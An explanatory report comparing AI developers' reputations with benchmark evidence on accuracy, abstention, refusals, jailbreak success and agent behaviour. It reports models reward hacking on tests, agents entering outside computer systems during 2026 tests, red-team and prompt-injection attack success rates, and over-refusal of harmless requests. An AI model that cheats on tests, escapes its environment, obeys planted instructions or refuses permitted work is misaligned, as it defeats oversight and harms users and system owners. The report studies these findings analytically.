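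Even a good index doesn't measure how reliable a model is at one job. Artificial Analysis averages nine evaluations, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Only 5% of the total weight goes to avoiding false answers when a model doesn't know the right one. A model can also do unusually well or badly at a particular task, whatever its overall score.

### A leading developer and the best developer

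The company with the leading model changes often. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the institute's Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and half of the leading models stayed on top for about seven weeks or less.

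If leads ended at a constant rate with that median, a model on top today would have about an 8% chance of still leading in six months. Its developer would have a better chance, because a company can overtake its own model or regain the lead with another. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4, over a slightly longer period, which suggests that at least five of the 17 changes kept the lead within one company. The lead on Artificial Analysis's index changed even faster in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic led in late October, lost the lead to Google and had regained it by the end of November.

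Anthropic therefore had the best model, lost the lead and regained it within about five weeks. It was a leading developer throughout, in the sense that its best model was usually close to the top. Because a reputation changes slowly, it can reflect a developer's usual standing much better than it can reflect who has the best model at a given time. When version 5 of the index came out, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and the same few companies keep appearing near the top of both indexes.

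The leading group is also fairly stable over longer periods. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, while Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. That lag matters a lot to someone who needs the most capable model available, but less to the bookkeeper if models could already sort receipts well enough seven months ago. A new model from a Chinese company may therefore match one that a famous American company released last spring and still sells.

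The exact order of the top models can change even when nobody releases anything. Hardy and colleagues recalculated the Open LLM Leaderboard after removing the influence of contributors, tuning and other factors from their estimates of general ability. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% remained in the top 1%. In its comparison on work tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis rates Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26. These differences are too small to establish the order of the three developers.

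Companies' own announcements can make these small gaps look more meaningful than they are. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI noted its published scores for GPT-6 Astra were the highest at any effort setting, which controls how long the model works on an answer. A user whose app runs the model at lower effort may get worse answers. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two of the researchers behind *AI Cartography*, told Fortune that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so is good for its marketing. They also found that OpenAI's technical document did not always properly explain how the company ran the tests.

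Still, outright inflation of scores seems limited, at least on one well-known test. Epoch AI compared companies' reported scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with scores from its own runs. For seven models from seven companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, the two scores differed by less than three points, and chance could explain each difference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Epoch checked only one per company.

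### How often models decline to answer

Some companies do seem to have consistent habits in how often their models abstain.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from three companies on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had one right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". A second version replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct response. Every model answered each version three times at high effort.

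The table gives the abstention rates Wilcox and colleagues report, along with approximate shares of right and wrong answers calculated from those rates and their accuracy scores.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained | Abstained when no option was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 37% | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
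| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 21% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 3% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 48% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Google's two models rarely abstained, while Anthropic's three abstained often. OpenAI had models at both extremes. Sol got the most questions right and Astra almost never gave a wrong answer, so anyone who judged Astra by Sol's performance would have been badly mistaken.

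Most of these differences reflect how willing the models are to answer in general, more than how well they notice that the right answer is missing. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. When every option was wrong, Astra still picked one about a quarter of the time.

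The developer accounts for 37% of the differences in the "Abstained" column. The eight rates average 25.2%, and their squared distances from that average add up to about 4,332. The developers' averages are 6.2% for Google, 42.0% for Anthropic and 21.1% for OpenAI. If each model had its developer's average, the squared distances would add up to about 721 for Google's models, 845 for Anthropic's and 51 for OpenAI's, or 1,617 in total. Dividing 1,617 by 4,332 gives the 37%.

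The 37% share is not much higher than the 29% (two sevenths) that random labels would give on average. Of the 280 ways to divide these eight rates into groups of two, three and three, 83 give a share at least as large as the real one. The usual correction for small samples lowers the estimate to about 16%.

One model, Astra, also strongly affects the result. Without it, the developer's share is 97%, because each company's remaining models behave almost alike. If OpenAI had released Astra a few months later, a company's name would have looked like a nearly perfect guide to abstention in the same calculation. Eight models are too few to show whether Astra is an exception or the start of a new habit at OpenAI, and three companies are too few to estimate how much companies differ in general. The two Google models are also neighbouring versions of the same light model, so Google may look more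 consistent than it is.

AI models wrote and checked the benchmark's questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed any, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong. Wilcox and colleagues also used a single prompt that gave models the option to abstain, which chatbot users seldom do. They conclude that knowing a model's family is not enough to tell how it abstains, which fits OpenAI's models better than Anthropic's.

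An older benchmark, *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of the habits persist. The 25 models tested had to write short overviews of people, businesses, paintings and other subjects picked at random from Wikidata, a public database, and include three particular facts about each. An automated system checked the answers. It agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether an answer matched its subject and 88% of the time on individual facts. Ten of the models were commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, mostly released in 2025.

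Google's models abstained on 1.3% and 2.0% of questions, and Anthropic's on 36.9% and 49.4%. Those rates are close to the ones on the Arctic questions, which were put to a different generation of models. OpenAI's models again varied widely, from 0.3% for GPT-4.1 to 49.7% for GPT-5 mini. The developer accounts for 53% of the differences in abstention among the ten models, compared with 33% for random labels. So in both tests, "Claude abstains often" and "Gemini Flash seldom abstains" were good predictions, but no similar prediction could be made for OpenAI's models.

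The developer's name predicted accuracy much less well in the same data. Robertson and colleagues' accuracy score adjusts for question difficulty and gives partial credit for abstaining. Across the ten commercial models, the developer accounts for 27% of the variation in that score, less than random labels would on average. Whether the model was a lighter one (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4) accounts for 72%, compared with 11% for random labels. GPT-5 scored 65.6% and GPT-5 mini 49.6%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.4%. Ten models is a very small sample, but the result agrees with what Hardy and colleagues found about size on the open leaderboard.

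### False answers

Declining to answer is useful only if it replaces false answers. Researchers call a confident false answer a hallucination, and they measure its frequency in several ways. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals.

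Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a main score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The main score's scale from −100 to 100 suggests that it is the percentage of answers right minus the percentage wrong. If so, out of 100 questions, Fable gets about 68 right and 22 wrong and leaves 10 unanswered or partly answered, while Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong and leaves 37 unanswered or partly answered.

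On the Arctic questions, Google's models nearly always answered and Fable often abstained. These Google models were from the lighter Flash line, and the two tests differ in format and settings, so the reversal doesn't prove that either company changed its approach. But a user who learned from the Arctic questions that Google's models guess and Anthropic's hold back would have expected the opposite of what happened on the other test.

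The lowest hallucination rate has also moved from company to company. When GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, Artificial Analysis listed xAI's Grok 4.20 as having the lowest rate, at 17%. When GPT-6 Astra had the highest main score, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knows few of the answers and declines most of the questions. By version 1.1, the lowest was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. A company that advertises the lowest hallucination rate may therefore be selling a model that seldom answers, so the claim means little without the accuracy figure.

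Which company's model is more reliable on this test depends on how long a false answer takes to repair. Suppose each question that a model leaves unanswered takes one minute to look up. The bookkeeper needs ten minutes to repair each mistake, so he would spend about 230 minutes on Fable's 100 answers and about 83 on Carbon's. If he needed only one minute per mistake, he would spend about 32 minutes on Fable's answers and 41 on Carbon's. The totals are equal when a mistake takes about a minute and a half to repair.

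## Whether a reputation for safety predicts safe behaviour

An AI company's reputation for safety combines its own conduct with its models' behaviour. Conduct includes the policies the company publishes, the tests it runs before a release, and what it discloses when something goes wrong. Behaviour is what a model does when, for example, a user asks for help with a fraud or a stranger hides an instruction in a document. Good conduct probably improves behaviour, because a company is unlikely to fix faults it hasn't looked for. But a model can violate its developer's excellent policy, or behave well even if its developer publishes almost nothing.

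The bookkeeper is unlikely to ask for help with a crime. He would care more whether an assistant refuses to sort the receipts of a client who runs a gun shop, or whether hidden instructions in a forged invoice could make it email a client's bank details to a thief. He can learn little about either from even a good company whistleblowing policy.

### What company ratings measure

The newest broad rating of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. It also surveyed the companies about matters they don't usually publish.

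| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | No |
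| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

Four of the 37 indicators are models' results on safety benchmarks. All four are in the "current harms" domain, alongside watermarking, privacy, military use and the handling of incidents. Most of the others concern conduct, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

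Meta came fourth overall in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that have published no safety framework. But both companies beat Meta on current harms, the domain closest to model behaviour. The institute notes that Alibaba's models did better on the benchmarks than it expected.

The five companies that answered the survey are also the five with the highest scores. If answering were unrelated to the score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies with good practices have more reason to answer, so the match may partly reflect real differences. But answering is itself one of the indicators, and it gives the experts evidence they cannot get about companies that don't answer. Two equally careful companies could therefore get different grades because one discloses more. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40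 pontos* (2026) similarly notes that a transparency index from Stanford and other universities, on which IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI 14, measures what companies disclose, and that a secretive company can make a good model.

A developer's conduct can also change faster than its reputation. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that the four top-rated companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Someone who trusted these companies because of those pledges would now be relying on promises that no longer hold in their original form.

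### Whether models follow their makers' rules

Some companies publish rules for how their models should behave, so researchers can check whether the models follow them. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) split three such documents into separate statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate situations that would test each statement and write prompts based on them, then kept 20 prompts per statement. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts, and a judge model assessed whether each answer followed the statement.

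The main result uses a deliberately low bar, which is whether a company's model follows the company's own rules according to a judge model from the same company. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Averaging over judges from all three companies changed the scores little, so bias towards models from the judge's own company doesn't seem to explain the gaps. The researchers chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so the scores don't measure how often the models break rules in ordinary conversations.

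Google's low score is weak evidence that Google breaks its promises. The 23 rules behind the score come from a 2022 paper about Sparrow, a research chatbot, but the researchers tested Gemini models that Google released years later. They also scored each company against its own promises, so a company that promises only easy things will score better than one that promises to be tactful, politically balanced and brief.

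Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's rules better overall than OpenAI's own models did, although they did badly on the rule that refusals should be short and free of preaching. A user therefore can't tell from a published rulebook which company's model follows it most closely.

Obeying a rule isn't always safe. OpenAI's document tells the assistant to respond to an emergency with a disclaimer and generic advice. Most models scored badly on this rule, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the judges marked them down for trying to help, in one example by explaining how to perform CPR. They blame the wording of the rule. A company whose model followed it exactly would score higher for adherence, but the model might let somebody die.

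### Refusals and harmful answers

Users may well take a model's frequent refusals as a sign of a careful company. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested whether models that refuse more are in fact safer. They gave 21 open-weight models four sets of harmful and harmless prompts, containing about 340,000 prompts in all. The harmless prompts included questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. They also used two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, to classify every response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

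Across the 21 models, the over-refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.032, *p* = 0.89). Results on one of the four sets, OR-Bench, show how the two can combine:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 0.8% | 0.2% |
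| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B (an Indian model) | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still carried out more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures. With only 21 models, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and +0.41. A moderate link could therefore exist, but refusals are clearly a poor substitute for measuring harmful answers.

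Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal of harmless prompts and compliance with harmful ones are both more stable within a family of models than between families, which would help anyone who judges a model by its maker. Their statistical test compares three generations of small Llama models with three generations of small Qwen models on prompts about hateful statements. The Llama models refused 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6% of the harmless prompts, and the Qwen models refused 3.2%, 2.7% and 3.3%. Family accounts for 59% of the variation in these rates, compared with 20% when the family labels are assigned at random. If the families were alike, a gap this large would still occur about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.07). For harmful compliance, that probability is 14%, and even a real difference would hardly matter, because none of the six models gave unsafe answers to more than about 0.1% of the hateful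 prompts.

The Llama family's refusal rate more than doubled from one generation to the next and then halved. The larger Llama-3.3-70B refused only 2.0% of the same prompts, fewer than any Qwen model. Adding it and the two larger Qwen models to the comparison lowers the share of variation explained by model family from 59% to 36%, where random labels would be expected to explain 12.5%. Qwen's habits, by contrast, look consistent, much as Google's and Anthropic's did when researchers measured abstention.

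Harmful compliance is also harder to measure than refusal. The two judging models agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (*r* = 0.990) but rather poorly about harmful compliance (*r* = 0.356). One put Llama-3.1-8B's rate on the hateful prompts at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about half-refusals and answers wrapped in warnings. A manual check of 50 disagreements doesn't settle which judge was right, because it found one judge correct in 47 cases and the other in 41, which is impossible if their labels differed. A company's reputation for harmful answers could therefore depend a good deal on which model did the judging.

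### Whose model gave the harmful answers

DeepSeek-R1-7B had the highest harmful compliance rate on OR-Bench, but DeepSeek built it from another company's model. In 2025 DeepSeek released a very large model, R1, and six smaller ones made by distillation, which means training an existing model on examples written by a stronger one. DeepSeek's documentation and an NVIDIA model card both list Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, as the base for the 7B version. Alibaba's own general-purpose model of the same size had one of the best results on the benchmark.

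Dividing the blame requires comparing the model before and after DeepSeek's training. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this with Chinese prompts and a version of the mathematics model that Alibaba had trained further to follow requests. After distillation, harmful responses to risky questions fell from 7.1% to 3.0%, but refusals of those questions also fell, from 64.2% to 60.5%, and the model's accuracy at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions fell from 70.0% to 66.5%. On this evidence, DeepSeek didn't clearly make the 7B model less safe. There is also little reason to expect that its training made the model safer, since about 75% of the roughly 800,000 examples described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) are mathematics or code.

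The 32B version gives a better comparison, because Al Hasan and Biswas tested both DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B, which Zhang and colleagues identify as its base. DeepSeek's model carried out 15.7% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench, and Alibaba's carried out none. The research institute INSAIT assessed two more of the distilled models with the company LatticeFlow AI, and found them easier than their base models to divert from their task and to trick into revealing their instructions. DeepSeek may have removed the safety training, or it may have started from versions that lacked it, since its documentation for the 7B model names the plain mathematics model and not the instruction-tuned one. Either way, it released the models under its own name.

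The 29.7% therefore partly reflects DeepSeek's choice of base model and training, but it isn't an estimate for models that DeepSeek trained from scratch. Those may be no better. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded against the large R1.

### A stable ranking and a stable level

A reputation for safety is useful to a buyer mainly if it carries over to the next model. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), who work at the data company Appen, tested whether it does in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Twenty-six professionals who specialise in attacking AI systems wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half of the prompts were text, and half combined text with an image. The researchers gave all the prompts to four models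 from different developers, and later to a newer model from each developer. Annotators gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the answers were, without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Developer | Earlier model | Success rate | Later model | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | +10 points |
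| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% | +8 points |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% | −5 points |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% | −7 points |

The four developers rank in the same order both times. Across the eight models, the developer accounts for 95% of the variation in success rates, compared with 43% for random labels, and no other way of pairing the models gives a higher share. No pattern in the accuracy data was nearly as strong. Someone choosing between these four companies could have used the earlier results to pick the right one.

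Attack success rates were much less stable than the ranking of developers. Attacks on Claude succeeded about twice as often in the second round, while Mistral's models improved but remained the easiest to attack. Predicting that each developer's new model would match its old one would have given an average error of 7.5 percentage points, compared with about 11 for predicting the first round's average of 32% for every model. So although developers' names predicted the ranking perfectly, using them reduced the average error in predicting success rates by only about a third.

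Whether the ranking or the level matters depends on the decision. A parent choosing one of four chatbots for a teenager needs only the ranking, but a hospital that rejects any system on which more than 15% of such attacks succeed needs the level. The hospital would have approved Claude in the first round, and if it had then approved the successor because of the name, it would have accepted a model that failed the hospital's standard.

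Differences between the raters could explain part of the change in rates, since 17 people rated the first round and 12 the second. But a stricter or more lenient group would have shifted every rate in the same direction, and two rose while two fell. The newer Claude and GPT models also refused outright much less often than the older ones. Ford and colleagues suggest that Claude's low rates reflect a habit of refusing more than safer answers, so a change meant to make the models more helpful may also have led to more harmful answers. The paper's figures conflict in places. Its main text puts both first-round rates for Claude below 3%, which would make the later increase even larger than the table suggests.

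The study used single prompts in American English, and newer models have replaced all eight models it tested. It covered four developers over two rounds, so it shows that a ranking can persist but not how long rankings usually do.

### Company grades compared with model behaviour

The Safety Index can be roughly compared with these results. The index and the eight-release study rank the study's four developers in the same order: Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Mistral. Two unrelated rankings of four companies would be identical one time in 24. The refusal audit includes models from five of the rated companies. Harmful compliance on OR-Bench, averaged over each company's models, was zero for Google, 1.0% for Alibaba, 1.3% for Meta, 13.8% for Mistral and 22.7% for DeepSeek. The index ranks these five in the same order, except that it puts Meta ahead of Alibaba and DeepSeek ahead of Mistral.

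The grades seem to separate companies whose models carry out many harmful requests from those whose models carry out few. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts had seen benchmark results and criticised Mistral for poor ones. The models in both studies are also older than the evidence behind the grades. The comparisons are of little use for judging companies with similar scores, where a user would most need help.

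The security company Gray Swan runs a Frontier Hazard Tracker that applies 17 tests of its own to current models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for two hazards that arise when a model carries out tasks by itself. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the work. The other is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, as the thief did with the bookkeeper's invoice.

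The seven models that did best on reward hacking all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, more than the 50.9% for Grok 4.7 from xAI, which has an F in the index. On prompt injection, two other Google models did best, with Anthropic's models close behind. Attackers who made up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt had the same chance of working, about one in 650 would succeed against Argon and one in six against Nemotron.

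Google's C can't reflect both results. The bookkeeper, who feeds his assistant documents from strangers, has good reason to consider Argon, while a programmer who wants software that works, not just code that passes its tests, has good reason to avoid Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash is lighter than Argon, so model size may explain some of the difference.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the two closed models, Grok and Gemini Flash, cheated more than any open-weight model, although open models were generally easier to attack by prompt injection. The rule "closed models from big companies are safer" would therefore have been right about prompt injection but wrong about cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations and controls what it publishes, so its figures are more independent than a developer's own, though it also develops benchmarks with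 Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside computer systems during tests or training. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. These four companies rank highest in the Safety Index, whose evidence ends before the incidents of July to September. The incidents do not by themselves show that a reputation for safety is worthless, or that it is a warning sign.

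The incidents count against the idea that a leading company reliably contains its agents. In each, staff failed to seal off the agent's working environment, which was a failure of the company's conduct, and the agent went through the gap, which was a failure of the agent's behaviour. A customer who gives an agent access to real email and files is relying mostly on its behaviour, since there may be no sealed test environment around it.

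The number of publicly known incidents is a poor guide to which company's agents are the most dangerous. It is the product of four quantities: how many times the company ran its agents, how often a run went wrong, what share of the failures the staff noticed, and what share of those they disclosed. Only the second, the failure rate, describes the agents. The invented numbers below compare two companies.

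| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Runs in which an agent entered an outside system | 20 | 8 |
| Noticed by staff | 18 | 2 |
| Disclosed | 18 | 1 |

Newspaper readers would learn of 18 incidents at Company A and one at Company B, but B's agents are 20 times as likely per run to break into an outside system. A customer choosing between the two should prefer A, because its agents misbehave less often and its staff catch most of what goes wrong. The owners of the outside systems might see it differently, since A's agents broke into more of them in total.

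A clean record can be weak evidence of safety. If a small developer has run its agents 1,000 times without an incident, the true rate could be as high as three per 1,000, which would produce a clean record about 5% of the time. For Company A, that rate would have meant 3,000 break-ins. Small differences in incident counts are also weak evidence when the totals are small. If two companies ran equally safe agents the same number of times and had five incidents between them, one company would have at least four of the five about 38% of the time.

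The risk of an incident also depends on the kind of run. An agent that sorts receipts has few occasions to attack another computer, while one in a cybersecurity test may be told to attack a simulated target and then attack a real one by mistake. Companies that test for dangerous abilities put their agents in that position more often, so careful testing can cause incidents.

Differences in disclosure distort the comparison most. Suppose that half of all developers disclose every incident and the other half disclose none, and that 60% of each group have had one. A developer that has reported nothing then has a 71% chance of belonging to the group that never reports, and a 43% chance of having had an incident, compared with 60% for developers in general. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety at best. The Safety Index includes an indicator for reporting serious incidents,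 so a company can gain credit there for the same disclosure that drives customers away. If customers penalise only the companies that disclose incidents, every company has a reason to look for them less closely and publish less.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns is similarly ambiguous. It shows that OpenAI had trained a model it wasn't willing to release, but also that someone checked the model and that the findings could stop a release. A company that has never withdrawn a model may have had no unsafe ones, or may have released them. The decision is better evidence of conduct than a policy document because OpenAI had to give up a product, which makes it similar to the expensive signals that Liao and Sundar recommend. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety group, and an outsider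 can't tell from one cancelled release what those leaders would do next time.

The shelved model also isn't the one customers use. Gray Swan's tracker includes a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose 0.8% rate of reward hacking is the lowest iAfrica reports. That is an encouraging result on cheating in 25 test scenarios, but it doesn't measure whether an agent stays out of systems it has no permission to enter.

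## Uneven ability across tasks

In Gray Swan's tests, two Google models were the hardest to hijack with planted instructions, while another Google model was among the worst for cheating. Accuracy is uneven too. A company may deserve its good reputation and still sell a model that does badly at the task a customer needs.

### When the better model is the worse choice

Say the bookkeeper wants help with three jobs. These invented scores show what percentage of each job two assistants get right.

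| | Letters to clients | Tax guidance | Receipts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 95 | 90 | 70 | 85 |
| Assistant B | 80 | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Average | 87.5 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |

Assistant A scores five points higher than Assistant B on average but 15 points lower on receipts. If scores depended only on general quality and task difficulty, A would score 80 on receipts: the overall average of 82.5, plus 2.5 because A is generally better, minus 5 because receipts are generally harder. A actually scores 70, and the ten-point difference is a model-task interaction, the part of a score that comes from a model being unusually good or bad at one task. B scores ten points higher on receipts than its general quality and the task's difficulty would suggest.

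The squared distances, calculated as they were for developers, are 37.5 for the assistants' general quality, 100 for the difficulty of the jobs and 300 for the interaction between assistant and job. If we exclude difficulty, the interaction accounts for 89% of the remaining differences.

The earlier formula for the developer's share left this interaction inside the remainder. Taking it out gives, for a single task,

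developer's share = *V*(developer) / [*V*(developer) + *V*(model) + *V*(model × task) + *V*(remainder)],

where *V*(developer) now stands for the variance in developers' usual advantage across all tasks.

An index averages many tasks, so a model's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. With *n* unrelated tasks of equal weight, the variances of the interaction and the remainder both shrink to 1/*n* of their size. In an invented example with variances of 20 for the developer, 20 for the model, 40 for the interaction and 20 for the remainder, the developer's usual advantage accounts for 20% of the variance on a single task and 43% on an index of nine tasks. Knowing that advantage would cut a typical prediction error by 11% for the single task and 24% for the index. A reputation based on indexes can therefore be accurate but much less useful than it seems to someone who needs a model for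 one task.

### Interaction or luck

The scores in the table could also be partly luck. Assistant A may have done unusually badly with receipts, and a single test can't show whether it would score 70 again. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeated each test up to 30 times. It tested 12 models from six companies on six kinds of problem, including short Python programs, university science questions, arithmetic puzzles and sonnets with a fixed rhyme scheme.

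Potatmitis and colleagues divided the variance in their results among possible causes. Overall differences between runs accounted for only 0.6%, the amount of text the models wrote accounted for 0.8%, and 26.7% remained unexplained. The other 72% or so came from average differences between models and between tests, the difficulty of individual questions, and models doing unusually well or badly on particular tests and particular questions. They name question difficulty and these unusually good or bad results on particular tests and questions as the main causes.

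Despite the 0.6%, a model can often give different answers to the same question. Suppose an assistant sorts the same 100 receipts three times and gets 80 right each time, but misses different receipts. No run is better than another, yet many individual answers have changed. In this analysis, such changes should fall into the unexplained 26.7%, because the calculation has already allowed for the model, the question and how well they suit each other. Luck therefore probably matters a good deal for a single answer but very little for the average of a hundred.

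Luck can reverse a close comparison. On questions that require facts from several documents, OpenAI's o4-mini beat Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so someone who ran each model once would have missed the difference about one time in eight.

### The software around the model

If the bookkeeper wants an agent to open his files and fill in a spreadsheet, the result also depends on the agent's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and turns its text into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how much difference scaffolds make. Several of them also worked on the Open LLM Leaderboard study. They analysed 29,923 pass-or-fail attempts at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting one model at two effort settings as two models.

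About 60% of the variation came from some benchmarks and tasks being harder than others. The table shows how much came from the models and scaffolds, according to the researchers' preferred method.

| Source of variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Some models are better in general | 3.2% |
| Some models are unusually good or bad at particular tasks | 4.0% |
| Some scaffolds are better in general | 4.0% |
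| Some scaffolds are unusually good or bad with particular tasks | 5.5% |

Hardy and colleagues conclude that agent builders would have to choose a model and a scaffold for each new task, which they admit is far from ideal.

The evidence that task-specific effects exceed general ones is stronger for scaffolds than for models. All five statistical methods in the paper estimated a larger effect for the scaffold-task interaction than for scaffolds in general. Four of the five found the same pattern for models, but the fifth put the model-task interaction at only 0.4%, against 3.3% for models in general. According to the paper, this method can wrongly shrink a component to almost nothing when the data are patchy, as these are. Even with the preferred method, the plausible ranges for the two model figures overlap. The safest conclusion is that a model's general advantage and its advantage on a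 particular task are about the same size.

General ability also looks small partly because the models are similar. Hardy and colleagues point out that the same tests might separate a wider range of models much better. But a buyer choosing between leading companies is also comparing similar models.

One of the nine benchmarks, GAIA, includes work close to the bookkeeper's. In one task, the agent has to total a fast-food chain's food sales, excluding drinks, from an Excel file. Hardy and colleagues measured how reliably each benchmark ranks its entries on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that new tasks and conditions would not change the order. GAIA scored 0.99 for ranking combinations of a model and a scaffold, but only 0.32 for ranking models alone. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the 0.32 only to about 0.33, because the uncertainty comes from the scaffolds, and GAIA's entries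 used just two. A buyer can therefore trust GAIA's ranking of complete agents far more than any conclusion about whose model is best at this kind of work.

### Changing places

Models rank differently on different benchmarks, which would not happen if general ability were all that mattered. Hardy and colleagues compared the rankings on their nine benchmarks two at a time. The rank correlation averaged 0.22 across the 36 pairs, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. A model that beats another on one benchmark therefore also beats it on a second about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

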